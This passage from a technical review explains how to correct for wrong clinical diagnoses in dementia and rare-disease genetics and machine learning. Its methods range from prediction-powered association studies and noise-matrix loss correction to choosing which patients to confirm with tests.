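A confirmed subset can correct both faults. The researcher predicts the label for everyone, including the people whose true status is known, and estimates each variant's effect three times:

corrected effect = *T* + *w* × (*U* − *L*).

*T* is the effect on the true label in the confirmed group, *L* is the effect on the predicted label in the same group, and *U* is the effect on the predicted label in the unconfirmed group. If the confirmed people are a random sample, *U* and *L* differ only by chance, so the bracket averages zero and adds no bias. The bracket helps correct chance errors in *T* because they tend to come with similar errors in *L*, which can be detected by comparing *L* with *U*, since *U* comes from a much larger group. The weight *w* should be high when the predictions are good and near zero when they are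 poor.

For the red-cell variant, *U* and *L* might both be 0.05 while *T* is 0. The corrected effect would then be 0, whereas a study that used only *U* would have reported a false effect of 0.05 with great confidence.

POP-GWAS applies this idea to each variant separately. According to the review *From Foundations to Frontiers*, it needs only the summary results of the three analyses, so teams can use it without sharing individual records. Its software, *POP-TOOLS* (2024), includes a sample-size calculator and has supported rare variants since November 2024.

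These methods belong to a wider family called prediction-powered inference. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that such methods remain valid when the predictions are poor, but lose their gain in precision. This guarantee of validity fails if researchers train the model on the same people they use to estimate the effects. The model then looks more accurate than it is, and the confidence intervals are too narrow.

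With clinical labels, the confirmed group must also resemble the rest, or the analysis must correct for verification bias, and the "true" labels must be correct. *Genetic association studies using disease liabilities from deep neural networks* ran association studies for 44 traits on a model's predicted probabilities, and that model's "gold standard" labels were groups of diagnosis codes. Using those codes as *T* would correct the results towards all cases given the code, including the misdiagnosed ones.

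Some recent work tries to improve the labels. Dahl, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Phenotype integration improves power and preserves specificity in biobank-based genetic studies*, combine several measures of depression to gain power without losing specificity. For Alzheimer's disease, Goudey, Saint‐Jalmes and colleagues (2025), in *Machine‐learning derived proxy phenotypes for Alzheimer's disease genome‐wide association study by proxy*, treat choosing a proxy label as a prediction problem instead of using a fixed rule about family history. A better proxy should reduce dilution, but it still needs a confirmed subset for the reasons Salerno and colleagues give.

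### How the errors reach later models

Other projects use gene lists and variant weights from association studies but rarely recheck the original diagnoses. For example, a model that ranks candidate genes for Alzheimer's disease might treat published loci as correct answers. If those loci include a frontotemporal dementia gene, the model learns to favour similar genes. Escott-Price and Hardy report that drug trials in Alzheimer's patients have already targeted frontotemporal dementia genes.

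Later studies can also add their own proxy labels. *Enhancing nonlinear transcriptome- and proteome-wide association studies via trait imputation* tried two labelling schemes, one of which counted anyone with an affected parent or sibling as an Alzheimer's case, the same as a diagnosed patient. Such studies link a disease to gene activity and protein levels, so wrong labels can produce what looks like a biological mechanism.

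Random labelling errors shrink all the weights in a polygenic score by about the same proportion, which adds noise to people's ranking but otherwise leaves it intact. Errors that come from a second disease instead add some of that disease's weights to the score. A person can then rank high for "Alzheimer's risk" because of variants for Lewy body disease, and a test on patients with similar labelling errors would count that ranking as correct.

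A genetic score can also divide patients diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease into groups with different outcomes partly because some of them have another dementia. *Patient stratification by genetic risk in Alzheimer's disease* found that the number of APOE ε4 copies helped to separate ADNI patients whose biomarkers supported Alzheimer's from those who had probably been misdiagnosed. That could help a trial exclude misdiagnosed patients, but a developer might mistake the groups for subtypes of Alzheimer's.

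Before using a gene list or a set of weights, a developer should find out how the original study defined its cases and what share were proxies or model predictions. A convenient starting point is *Navigating the blurred boundary* (Xavier and Pinto, 2025), which reviews the quality of diagnosis in the most prominent Alzheimer's studies. The better check is to re-estimate the important associations under several definitions of the disease, as *The proportion of Alzheimer's disease attributable to apolipoprotein E* does for APOE, using clinical diagnosis, neuropathology and a combination of the two. For variants with much smaller effects, there may be too few confirmed cases to give a clear answer. In that case, the developer should mark the gene as associated with clinically diagnosed dementia rather than with Alzheimer pathology.

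## Training a model on unconfirmed diagnoses

A diagnostic model must make a prediction for each patient, whereas an association study averages over thousands of people. Developers who have many clinical diagnoses but few confirmed ones can choose among several training methods designed to infer the true disease from the recorded diagnosis. Each method relies on an assumption about how errors in the recorded diagnoses arose, and can make a model worse if that assumption is false.

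### What ordinary training learns

A model trained on clinical diagnoses estimates the recorded probability of Alzheimer's disease, meaning the chance that a doctor would diagnose it in a patient with the same features. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, relate this recorded probability to the true one:

recorded probability = (1 − *ρ*₁) × true probability + *ρ*₀ × (1 − true probability).

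Here *ρ*₁ is the share of people with the disease whose label misses it, and *ρ*₀ is the share of people without the disease who receive the label anyway. In the Munich brain bank, *ρ*₁ was 22.7% and *ρ*₀ was 10.5%. With those rates,

recorded probability = 0.105 + 0.668 × true probability.

| True probability of Alzheimer's | Recorded probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5% |
| 25% | 27.2% |
| 50% | 43.9% |
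| 75% | 60.6% |
| 100% | 77.3% |

The probability of a recorded diagnosis rises with the probability of the disease, so with enough data the model still ranks patients in the right order. A clinic that only wants to know which 100 patients to scan first could use the model as it is.

The model outputs 50% when the true probability is 59%, so the usual 50% cut-off would classify patients with a true probability between 50% and 59% as negative, even though they more likely than not have the disease. The developer can lower the cut-off to 43.9%, or convert each output to the true probability by subtracting 0.105 and dividing by 0.668, which turns an output of 60% into 74.1%.

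Cannings and colleagues prove when the 50% cut-off needs no adjustment. The two error rates must add up to less than 100%, and every patient must satisfy

(*ρ*₁ − *ρ*₀) / ((2 × true probability − 1) × (1 − *ρ*₀ − *ρ*₁)) < 1.

If the two error rates are equal, the left side is zero and the cut-off holds for any error rate below 50%. This is true even if the rates vary between patients, as long as the two are equal for patients with the same features. With the Munich rates, the condition fails for exactly the patients between 50% and 59%.

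The proof concerns the best possible classifier, and some methods never reach its accuracy. Cannings and colleagues simulated data in which 10% of cases belonged to the rarer class, then flipped 30% of the training labels. Two common methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, approached the lowest possible error rate as the training set grew. The error rate of linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, stayed well above that minimum.

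Neural networks can also memorise individual wrong labels. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images of bowel tissue after corrupting labels at random at a 50% noise rate. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked at 94% and then fell to 52% by the end of training. Early stopping, which ends training when accuracy peaks on a validation set, gave 93% even though that set also had wrong labels. When the simulated errors fell on images that a model easily confused, early stopping gave 76% and full training 57%. Early stopping takes almost no extra effort, so it belongs in the baseline for judging more elaborate methods.

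### Correcting the loss with a noise matrix

The loss is the penalty a model receives for each prediction during training. Instead of converting the outputs afterwards, a developer can build the noise matrix into the loss:

1. The model estimates a patient's true probability of Alzheimer's, say 90%.
2. The noise matrix converts this into the probability of a recorded Alzheimer's diagnosis, 0.105 + 0.668 × 0.9, or 70.6%.
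3. The loss compares that figure with the recorded label. If the record names another disease, the penalty is −log(0.294), or 1.22. Without the correction it would be −log(0.1), or 2.30.
4. Training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty. Afterwards, the developer uses the estimate from step 1.

The penalty for contradicting the record is smaller because the matrix already allows for some wrong records. Another version of the method changes the loss so that, averaged over the possible label errors, it equals the loss on the true label. With the Munich rates, the corrected loss for a patient labelled "Alzheimer's" is

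1.34 × (loss if Alzheimer's is true) − 0.34 × (loss if it is not).

The subtraction cancels the average effect of the wrongly labelled patients, at the price of more random variation.

Both versions need an accurate matrix, which usually means a random sample of confirmed cases from the same kind of clinic. In the São Paulo study, sensitivity was similar to Munich's, but 53% of dementia patients without Alzheimer's received an Alzheimer's label. With those rates, a recorded probability of 60% corresponds to a true probability of 28%, compared with 74% under Munich's rates.

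A badly wrong matrix often drives the model's estimates towards 0% or 100%. Under the Munich matrix, for example, the predicted probability of a recorded Alzheimer's diagnosis cannot exceed 77.3%. If doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's in 90% of some group of similar patients, the model could get closest to that rate only by estimating nearly 100% for each of them. Many estimates near 0% or 100% are therefore a warning. A more direct check uses patients whose diagnosis has been confirmed or ruled out, and tests whether about three-quarters of those given an estimate of 70–80% have the disease.

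### When the error rate depends on the patient

A single matrix cannot describe errors that vary with a patient's age. The invented rates below show what happens if older patients receive too many Alzheimer's diagnoses and younger ones too few.

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's cases missed in this age group | 25% | 15% |
| Others wrongly labelled in this age group | 5% | 30% |
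| True probability for this patient | 60% | 50% |
| Recorded probability | 47% | 57.5% |
| After correction with the Munich matrix | 55% | 70% |

The younger patient is more likely to have Alzheimer's, but the model ranks the older one higher. Correcting both predictions with the same matrix rescales them without changing their order, so the ranking stays wrong. A separate matrix for each age group would recover the true probabilities, 60% for the younger patient and 50% for the older one. That requires patients with confirmed diagnoses in every group, and it only helps with features the developer thought to check.

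Ma and colleagues tested two methods that estimate the matrix from the noisy data, without any confirmed cases. On images of skin lesions with simulated feature-dependent errors in about half the labels, ordinary training ended at 55% accuracy and the two matrix methods at 38% and 18%. A matrix measured on confirmed cases might have done better, but a single matrix would still not have captured how the errors varied from image to image.

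### The individual errors that remain

Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how loss correction affects individual patients in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*. They took five clinical datasets, treated the existing labels as true, and changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative. They trained models on the altered labels with and without the correction.

On a dataset for predicting death, with 40% of the positive labels changed, the correction cut a logistic regression model's error rate from 33.2% to 19.4%. Regret stayed at 19.5%. This is the team's term for the share of patients whose training labels give the wrong impression of whether the model's prediction is right.

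Regret did not change, almost by definition. With two classes, a wrong label makes a right prediction look wrong or a wrong one look right, and no training method changes which labels are wrong. The correction did change the kind of regret, reducing wrong predictions that appeared right from 17.3% of patients to 5.8%. The corrected model is clearly better, but its developer still cannot tell from the training labels which patients it is wrong about, so good average performance is weak support for acting on one patient's prediction.

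Nagaraj and colleagues propose a way to identify ambiguous patients. They use the noise matrix to draw many plausible versions of the true labels and train a new model on each. A patient is ambiguous if the predictions and the plausible labels often disagree. On one dataset, with 20% of the positive labels changed, withholding predictions for the 40% most ambiguous patients reduced the error on the rest by 6.6% compared with choosing which predictions to withhold by the model's confidence.

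These experiments favored the correction because the researchers had added the noise themselves and knew its exact rate. Even so, on one dataset where only 5% of the positives were changed, the correction raised the error from 33.1% to 33.7%. Correcting for very little noise may not be worthwhile.

### Positive and unlabelled cases

For many rare diseases, a recorded diagnosis is usually right but its absence means little, because most patients have never had the relevant test. Positive-unlabelled learning treats people without the diagnosis as unknown instead of healthy. If *c* is the share of people with the disease who have the diagnosis on record, and nobody has it wrongly, then

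recorded probability = *c* × true probability.

Dividing the model's output by *c* gives the true probability, so the result depends heavily on *c*. For monogenic diabetes, *c* was 6.4% in the American study and 67% in the British one. An output of 5% would mean a true probability of 78% with the American figure and 7.5% with the British one.

The simple version also assumes that diagnosed patients are a random sample of everyone with the disease. Jones and colleagues found that non-White participants with monogenic diabetes were more likely to be undiagnosed, so using one value of *c* for everyone would make their probabilities too low. Corrected probabilities above 100% show that *c* is too small for at least some patients. A less obvious sign that the assumption is wrong is that newly confirmed patients score lower than those diagnosed earlier.

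Estimating *c* requires testing a random sample of unlabelled people, which is expensive for rare diseases. If one person in 2,000 has an undiagnosed case, testing 10,000 people will find about five.

### RarePT and undiagnosed rare disease

Jordan, Vy and Do (2023), in *A deep learning transformer model predicts high rates of undiagnosed rare disease*, used diagnosis codes to look for people with unrecorded disease. Their model, RarePT, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. For each of 1,297 codes, they took 100 UK Biobank participants with the code and 100 without it. They hid the code and trained RarePT to predict it from each participant's age, sex and other codes. Training therefore treated everyone without a code as a true negative.

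RarePT predicts codes well. Across 155 rare codes, the odds of having the code were typically 48 times higher for participants whom the model flagged than for the rest. In the records of 3.3 million patients in New York, the figure was 30.6, which is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the habits of British hospitals. But Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the codes probably stand for common conditions that hospitals seldom record, such as gum inflammation and age-related long-sightedness, rather than rare diseases.

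The larger claim is that many of the apparent false positives are undiagnosed patients. The median rare code produced 2,135 flags, although each of these codes had fewer than 220 recorded cases. At that median, at least about 90% of the people flagged had no record of the disease. The claim depends on how many of them have it.

Jordan and colleagues looked for an answer in laboratory tests that UK Biobank ran when participants joined. Their doctors had generally not seen the results, so this evidence is independent of the codes. The team matched 32 disease codes with relevant tests, making 75 code-test pairs. Among people without the diagnosis, flagged participants had significantly more abnormal results in 47 of the 75 pairs, or 36 after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

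The model has therefore learned something beyond coding habits, but the effect is modest. In the median pair, flagged people had 1.57 times the odds of an abnormal result. If 5% of unflagged people had an abnormal result, 7.6% of flagged people would have one. Many abnormal results also have other causes.

Jordan and colleagues estimate that, for the median disease tested, 83% of cases are undiagnosed. They measured RarePT's false-positive rate in people whose test result was close to the population average, then applied that rate to everyone else without the diagnosis. They attributed any flags beyond the expected number of false positives to undiagnosed disease. But people with less typical results may be sicker in general, have more codes, and so be falsely flagged more often. Suppose that RarePT flags 80 of 10,000 people with less typical results and no diagnosis, and that it catches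 30% of true cases. A false-positive rate of 0.5% implies about 100 undiagnosed cases, while a rate of 0.7% implies about 34.

Some of the "undiagnosed" people may also have already had a diagnosis, because the UK Biobank codes came from hospital stays and could miss a disease that a family doctor had diagnosed and treated. Jordan and colleagues leave detailed follow-up by doctors to future studies. The laboratory results justify using RarePT to suggest whom to examine, but they do not confirm the disease in any one person, and the 83% is best read as a hypothesis.

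### Soft labels

A soft label replaces "Alzheimer's" or "not Alzheimer's" with a probability. If two of three neurologists diagnose Alzheimer's, the label might be 67%, and the developer trains the model to predict 67% rather than a definite yes or no. The method requires several independent opinions per patient, or one doctor's stated confidence. Labels based on votes assume that the share of votes matches the chance of disease. The developer can check this by taking patients whose true diagnosis is known and counting how many of those with a two-to-one vote for Alzheimer's have the disease.

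Votes measure disagreement among doctors, which can be low even when the diagnosis is wrong. If three neurologists all mistake Lewy body disease for Alzheimer's, the label will be Alzheimer's with 100% confidence. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Medical Image Classification with Label Noise Using Dual-uncertainty Estimation*, also point out that a standard disagreement score is the same for a one-to-one split as for a three-to-three split. They consider the diagnosis more uncertain in the three-to-three case and adjust the score accordingly.

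Using the predictive values from an autopsy study as soft labels makes the distortion worse. In Munich, 75% of people diagnosed with Alzheimer's had the disease, as did 9.4% of those with another diagnosis, so a developer might label the two groups 75% and 9.4%. Doctors diagnose Alzheimer's in 77.3% of patients who certainly have it, so the average label for these patients would be 0.773 × 75% + 0.227 × 9.4%, or 60%. The model would learn to give 60% to patients whose true probability is 100%. A useful soft label has to draw on evidence about the individual patient, not just on the average reliability of the diagnosis.

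### Candidate sets for genes

For a patient labelled with a set of candidate genes, the loss is

−log(sum of the model's probabilities for the genes in the set).

For example, an untested patient with a Stargardt-like retina has three candidate genes: ABCA4, PRPH2 and PROM1. If the model gives them probabilities of 70%, 15% and 5%, the sum is 90% and the loss is only 0.11. A patient with the same scan and a reliable negative test for ABCA4 has only PRPH2 and PROM1 as candidates, so the sum is 20% and the loss is 1.61. This second patient therefore has a much larger effect on training.

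Training raises the total probability of the genes in the set, but it credits each gene in proportion to its current probability. For the untested patient, 78% of the credit goes to ABCA4. An early preference for the most common gene can therefore reinforce itself, and only confirmed cases or informative negative tests will counteract it. The model learns nothing from a set that lists every gene it can predict, because those probabilities always sum to 100%.

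Besides a complete list of candidate genes, the method needs each patient's negative test results and some confirmed cases for every gene. It also assumes that a patient's candidate set gives no further information about which gene in it is correct. This assumption fails if doctors order a certain panel only when they suspect one particular gene on it. Developers should check accuracy separately for each gene. If the model keeps ranking ABCA4 first for patients with confirmed PRPH2 variants, the candidate sets were not enough for it to distinguish the two genes. If it persistently favours genes outside a patient's set, the candidate list may be incomplete.

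### Filtering suspect labels

Filtering methods look for wrong labels and remove them. Confident learning, a widely used version, works as follows:

1. Divide the patients into, say, five parts. Train on four and predict the fifth, and repeat until every patient has a prediction from a model that did not train on that patient's label.
2. For each diagnosis, average the predicted probability among the patients who have that label. This average is the diagnosis's threshold.
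3. Mark a label as suspect if the model's probability for a different diagnosis exceeds that diagnosis's threshold.
4. Remove the suspect labels and train again.

If the model gives patients labelled with Lewy body dementia an average probability of 40% for that disease, the method treats an "Alzheimer's" label as suspect when the model gives that patient a 55% probability of Lewy body dementia. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no confirmed cases. It assumes that when the model and a label disagree, the label is usually wrong, which is plausible for scattered typing or coding errors.

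A filter that removes suspected label errors is much less likely to work when doctors make the same mistake repeatedly. *Deep learning reveals pathology-confirmed neuroimaging signatures* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2024) studied 131 people with dementia whose brains contained Lewy body disease. Doctors had diagnosed Lewy body dementia in 23 of them and Alzheimer's in 75. Most of the 131 also had another brain disease, so many of the Alzheimer's labels were incomplete rather than wrong. A model trained on these diagnoses would learn that signs of Lewy body disease usually go with the label "Alzheimer's". The filter could then treat some of the 23 correct labels as errors.

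A filter that discards the highest-loss examples early in training will remove patients with rare diseases first, even if doctors diagnose them perfectly. At that stage, the model has learned little more than how common each class is. If it assigns a rare class a probability of 2%, each correctly labelled patient in that class has a loss of −log(0.02), or 3.9, compared with 0.4 for a patient in a class assigned 67%.

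Ma and colleagues found that co-teaching, in which two networks each select the lowest-loss images for the other to learn from, can filter out rare classes. On skin-lesion images with 20% simulated label errors, co-teaching soon discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 80% for ordinary training. In a tissue dataset that the team had made unbalanced, co-teaching raised overall accuracy from 83% to 88% but did worse than ordinary training on the rare classes. Developers should therefore count how many patients the filter removes from each class, because overall accuracy does not always reveal these losses.

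One remedy is to give patients with doubtful diagnoses less weight instead of excluding them. Ju and colleagues do this for labels their model is uncertain about. They concede that their method still excludes some hard cases from rare classes at first, so they start with the cleaner labels and gradually bring back all the patients. Ma and colleagues suggest a separate selection threshold for each class.

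Another option is to replace doubtful labels using other evidence. *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels* (2026) used scores on tests of memory and thinking to assign new training labels to volunteers whose cognitive diagnoses no clinician had verified. Performance improved on a test set with clinically confirmed labels. This is evidence that the new labels measure cognitive impairment, but not that they identify the disease causing it.

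### Clinical labels first, confirmed labels second

A developer with 20,000 clinical diagnoses and 400 confirmed ones can first train a model on the clinical diagnoses, which teaches it to recognise useful patterns such as shrinkage of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it briefly on some of the confirmed cases, often with most of its internal settings fixed. Fine-tuning changes how the model uses those patterns to predict a disease.

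The approach requires no noise matrix. It assumes that features useful for predicting the diagnosis also help to predict the cause, and that the confirmed patients resemble those who will use the model. The developer must keep some confirmed cases back for testing. If the fine-tuned model does no better on these test cases than a simple model trained only on confirmed cases, the clinical labels have added nothing. If it does very well on the cases used for fine-tuning but poorly on the test cases, it has memorised the fine-tuning cases.

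A model can also learn from patients with unconfirmed diagnoses without using those diagnoses. In *Identifying dementia neuropathology using low‐burden clinical data*, Ren, Shahbaba and Stark (2025) predicted autopsy findings from information such as medical history, questionnaires and a brief memory test. Their semi-supervised model learned the general structure of the clinical data from 4,014 participants with autopsies and 36,621 without, and learned the link to pathology from the autopsied group. When each person had at least three visits, it predicted the amount of amyloid-related damage with an AUC of 0.785.

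Random forests and gradient boosting, two standard methods trained on the autopsied participants alone, did about as well. The 36,621 extra people may have made the model more representative, as Ren and colleagues hoped, but they did not clearly make it more accurate on the autopsied group.

A third design trains the model on both kinds of label at once. *Dynamic Classification of Latent Disease Progression with Auxiliary Surrogate Labels* (2024) treats the autopsy result as the true state and the diagnosis at each visit as an imperfect sign of it. This suits records in which the diagnosis changes over time, as it did for one participant in the paper's examples, who went from "Alzheimer's only" to "normal" at a later visit.

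### Dementia models trained on autopsy labels

Wang and colleagues trained a network on brain MRI scans from 423 people with dementia and autopsy results, and from 361 cognitively healthy controls. The network predicted separately whether each person had Alzheimer's, vascular or Lewy body disease. Separate predictions matter because 71% of the people with dementia had more than one of these diseases. The case for autopsy labels is clearest for vascular disease. Pathologists found it in 334 people, but doctors had diagnosed vascular dementia in only three, so a model trained on the clinical diagnoses would have had almost no examples of it.

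The network's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 84% for Alzheimer's, 84% for vascular disease and 62% for Lewy body disease. These figures are hard to interpret because they include healthy controls. If the controls count as free of all three diseases, a model that separated dementia from health perfectly but diagnosed all three diseases in everyone with dementia would score 88%, 90% and 78%. Perfect separation is not realistic from an MRI scan, but the calculation shows that balanced accuracy in this mixed group is a poor measure of how well a model tells the diseases apart.

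Other results are more persuasive. The network's Alzheimer's score rose with the spread of tau tangles and the density of plaques, and its Lewy body score rose with the stage of Lewy body disease. In a separate group of living patients with amyloid, only the Lewy body score was associated with the result of a spinal-fluid test for the protein that forms Lewy bodies.

Autopsy labels also allow a model to learn from simpler data. *Classification of AD and bvFTD using neuropsychological and neuropsychiatric variables* used cognitive tests and symptoms from the first visit to separate 1,498 people with Alzheimer's from 118 with a form of frontotemporal dementia that mainly changes behaviour. The AUC was 0.89–0.95, depending on the method. Accuracy was 80–90%, lower than the 93% that would result from always answering "Alzheimer's". The AUC is the better guide here, and it shows that these data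 distinguish the two diseases well.

In *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer's disease dementia assessment*, Qiu, Miller and colleagues (2022) trained their models on clinical diagnoses from NACC. Their best model combined MRI with other clinical data and separated diagnosed Alzheimer's from other diagnosed dementias with an AUC of 0.77. It recognised 97% of the Alzheimer's patients but only 19% of those with other dementias. They also compared their models' predictions with autopsy grades for 110 people. They report that the patterns the models detected corresponded closely with the damage pathologists found, so a model trained on clinical labels can evidently learn something about pathology.

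These studies don't show how much autopsy labels improve a model, because they used different patients, inputs and tasks. Ren and colleagues report positive predictive values of 0.71–0.99 for their model and cite 0.46–0.83 for clinical diagnosis in NACC data, but they warn that the two ranges are not directly comparable. A fair test would train the same model twice on one group of autopsied patients, once with their clinical diagnoses as labels and once with their autopsy results, and score both versions on other autopsied patients. It should also include a third version trained on all the available clinical diagnoses, since their greater number may partly make up for their errors.

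Not every dementia model needs autopsy labels. *Development and External Validation of a Machine Learning Model* (Kannenieks, Priede and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on NACC data to classify mild cognitive impairment and dementia. These are clinical states, so the study reasonably compared the model with clinicians' diagnoses in Latvia.

### Real and simulated noise in benchmarks

Much of the evidence for these training methods comes from datasets in which researchers changed correct labels on purpose. Wei and colleagues reviewed 60 medical studies and found that about a third did this. Researchers then know every true label, but the simulated errors may be easier to correct than those that doctors make.

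Ma and colleagues compared ten methods on both simulated and real label errors. The real errors came from community health workers' grades of retinal photographs, an older set of retinal grades that ophthalmologists later revised, and chest X-ray labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. The ranking changed with the type of error. Co-teaching was one of the two best methods for simulated feature-dependent errors. The two best methods for real errors limit how closely a network fits doubtful labels, and neither had led on simulated errors. A method's success on simulated errors is therefore a poor reason to choose it for a clinical dataset.

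Even these real errors differ from a diagnosis that names the wrong cause. The correct answers for the retinal photographs and X-rays came from experts who looked at the same images more carefully. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can correct for careless or inexperienced reading. It cannot show whether a method would identify Lewy body disease in a patient whom every expert would have diagnosed with Alzheimer's. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) also uses real errors, but its task is to outline structures in images, not to diagnose disease.

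### Choosing a method

A developer should first try ordinary training with early stopping, because several specialised methods did worse than ordinary training on skin lesions at a noise rate of 20%, about the rate of wrong Alzheimer's labels found in the NACC autopsies. The developer can then try a specialised method suited to how the errors arose, and keep it only if it does better on confirmed cases held out from training.

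| Situation | Method to try | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ranking matters, and error rates are similar in all groups | Ordinary training with early stopping | Ranking of confirmed cases, within and across groups |
| Probabilities matter, and a noise matrix from similar patients exists | Convert the outputs, or correct the loss | Whether about 70% of patients given 70% have the disease |
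| Error rates differ by age, hospital or another known feature | A separate matrix for each group | Enough confirmed cases in every group |
| Recorded diagnoses are reliable, but many cases are missing | Positive-unlabelled learning | Whether newly found cases score as high as known ones |
| Several doctors assessed each patient | Soft labels from their votes | Share with the disease at each split of the vote |
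| The disease is known, but the gene is untested or only partly tested | Candidate sets | Accuracy for each gene |
| Errors are scattered, as with typing mistakes | Filtering, with less weight instead of deletion | Number of patients affected in each class |
| Many clinical labels and a few hundred confirmed ones | Fine-tuning | Gain over training on confirmed cases alone |
| No confirmed cases | Ordinary training, with the output described as the probability of a diagnosis | Agreement with clinicians only |

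## Deciding which cases to confirm and updating provisional labels

Most of these training methods need some confirmed cases, and each confirmation takes a scan, a spinal-fluid test, a sequencing run or several hours of specialists' time. A developer who can afford 100 tests must choose which patients receive them. The best choice depends on whether the aim is to measure how many labels are wrong or to correct as many as possible.

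### Spending 100 tests on 1,000 patients

Suppose doctors diagnosed 1,000 patients with either Alzheimer's disease or another dementia, and 200 of the diagnoses are wrong. A developer trains several versions of a model on the diagnoses, leaving different patients out of each, and compares each patient's diagnosis with the prediction from a version that left that patient out.

| Model's prediction | Patients | Wrong diagnoses |
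|---|---|---|
| Confidently agrees with the doctor | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| Close to 50% | 200 | 70 (35%) |
| Confidently disagrees with the doctor | 100 | 60 (60%) |

The developer knows how many patients are in each group but not how many of the diagnoses are wrong. On average, four ways of spending the 100 tests would give these results:

| Plan | Tests in each group | Wrong labels corrected | Estimated error rate in all 1,000 |
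|---|---|---|---|
| Random patients | 70, 20, 10 | 20 | 20% (12–28%) |
| Uncertain cases only | 0, 100, 0 | 35 | None |
| Disagreements only | 0, 0, 100 | 60 | None |
| Mixed | 40, 20, 40 | 35 | 20% (12–28%) |

Testing the cases where the model and the doctor disagree corrects three times as many labels as random testing, so it improves the training set most. The 40 tests that support the doctor are also useful, because the model was confidently wrong about those patients and can learn from them. But the 60% error rate in this group doesn't measure the error rate among the other 900 patients, and a developer who applied it to the whole dataset would overstate the error threefold.

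The mixed plan avoids this problem because the developer picks patients at random within each group and records their chance of selection. That chance is 40/700 (5.7%) in the first group, 10% in the second and 40% in the third. The developer then weights each wrong label found by 1 / the patient's chance of selection, as in the correction for verification bias.

The tests find 4, 7 and 24 wrong labels in the three groups. Each wrong label represents 17.5, 10 or 2.5 patients, depending on the group, so the estimated total is 70 + 70 + 60 = 200 wrong labels, or 20%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 35%. The mixed plan estimates the error rate about as precisely as random testing and corrects 15 more labels. Weighting cannot correct the disagreement plan's estimate, because 900 patients had no chance of selection.

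If precision matters most, the number of tests in each group should be proportional to

*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *N* is the number of patients in the group and *p* is its error rate. Here that means 59, 27 and 14 tests, which narrows the interval to about 13–27%. The developer has to guess *p* in advance, or spend the first 30 or so tests at random to get a rough idea.

Some tests should always go to patients on whom the model and the doctor agree. In this example, those patients have 70 of the 200 wrong diagnoses, and testing only disagreements would miss them all. The number could be much larger in a real dementia dataset, because a model trained on doctors' diagnoses learns their systematic mistakes.

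### Active label cleaning

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, developed an influential way of choosing which labels to recheck. Unlike automatic filtering, it sends suspect labels to people instead of deleting them. The method ranks each case by

score = −log(model's probability for the recorded label) − entropy of the model's prediction.

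Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With two possible diagnoses, a patient scores 2.8 if the model gives the recorded label a probability of 5%, and 0 if it gives the label 50%. The method therefore starts with labels that the model's prediction clearly contradicts and leaves ambiguous cases for later, because those may need several readers before one answer has a majority.

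Bernhardt and colleagues simulated the process on photographs of everyday objects and on 26,684 chest X-rays, about 13% of which had wrong labels. At best, the method corrected labels four times as efficiently as random checking. Even with an ordinary network that had no special protection against label noise, it reached 90% correct labels on the X-rays with a third as many new readings as random selection.

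They also compared their score with one that ranks highest the cases where more information would most reduce the model's uncertainty. On the everyday photographs, selecting cases by either score raised a network's accuracy from 64% to 68%, but using the uncertainty score led to far fewer corrected labels. Testing uncertain cases is therefore a poor way to clean a dataset that other people will use, though it can be a reasonable way to improve a model.

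Another of their experiments shows how unrepresentative a targeted sample can be. The researchers mislabeled 40% of a set of photographs and let the method choose a tenth of the set for checking. Of the chosen photographs, 87% were mislabeled when the errors depended on the image, and 98% when the errors were random.

*Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos* later used a similar method. It trained a group of models on noisy labels, selected the 24,997 video frames with the highest error, and had people correct their labels. People can do this because surgical tools are visible in the frame. Bernhardt and colleagues' X-ray labels also came from radiologists who looked at the images again. For dementia diagnoses, the ranking would have to be used to choose cases for confirmatory tests instead of another reading.

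### Expert review

When no test is available, developers often ask a panel of experts to review the case, a process called adjudication. It works best when at least two experts read the same file separately and write down a diagnosis, their confidence and their main evidence before any discussion. They should be able to answer "cannot tell". The dataset should keep their separate answers as well as the final one, because experts often differ. Wei and colleagues found that studies of medical labelling report 5% to 40% variation between experts or between one expert's repeated readings.

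The reviewers should not see the model's answer. Spichak (2026), in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, reports that experts may defer to an AI system even when it is wrong. Aranzazu Viñas, a researcher interviewed by Spichak, thinks an AI's errors may be especially hard to notice in rare diseases, where doctors have less evidence to check them against. Her study suggests that doctors keep trusting an AI's judgement even after new clinical information contradicts it.

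The developer should give reviewers a mix of cases where the model agreed with the doctor and cases where it disagreed, without telling them which are which. Hiding the answer is not enough if reviewers know that every case was chosen because the model disagreed with the doctor. The developer should also remove the original diagnosis from the file, although this is difficult when the clinical notes mention it repeatedly.

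Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90% of cases.

If all the members of an expert panel misdiagnose the same 20% of patients, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. A panel can correct a careless reading or a misapplied criterion, but it cannot find a PRPH2 variant in a patient who has not been sequenced, so its label remains a clinical diagnosis.

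### Diagnoses that change during the illness

A diagnosis can also be wrong because it was made early. Vöglein and colleagues knew when doctors had diagnosed 209 of the 455 people in the Munich brain bank. The first diagnosis came an average of 3.8 years after symptoms began and the correct one after 4.5 years, but the gap between the two varied widely by disease.

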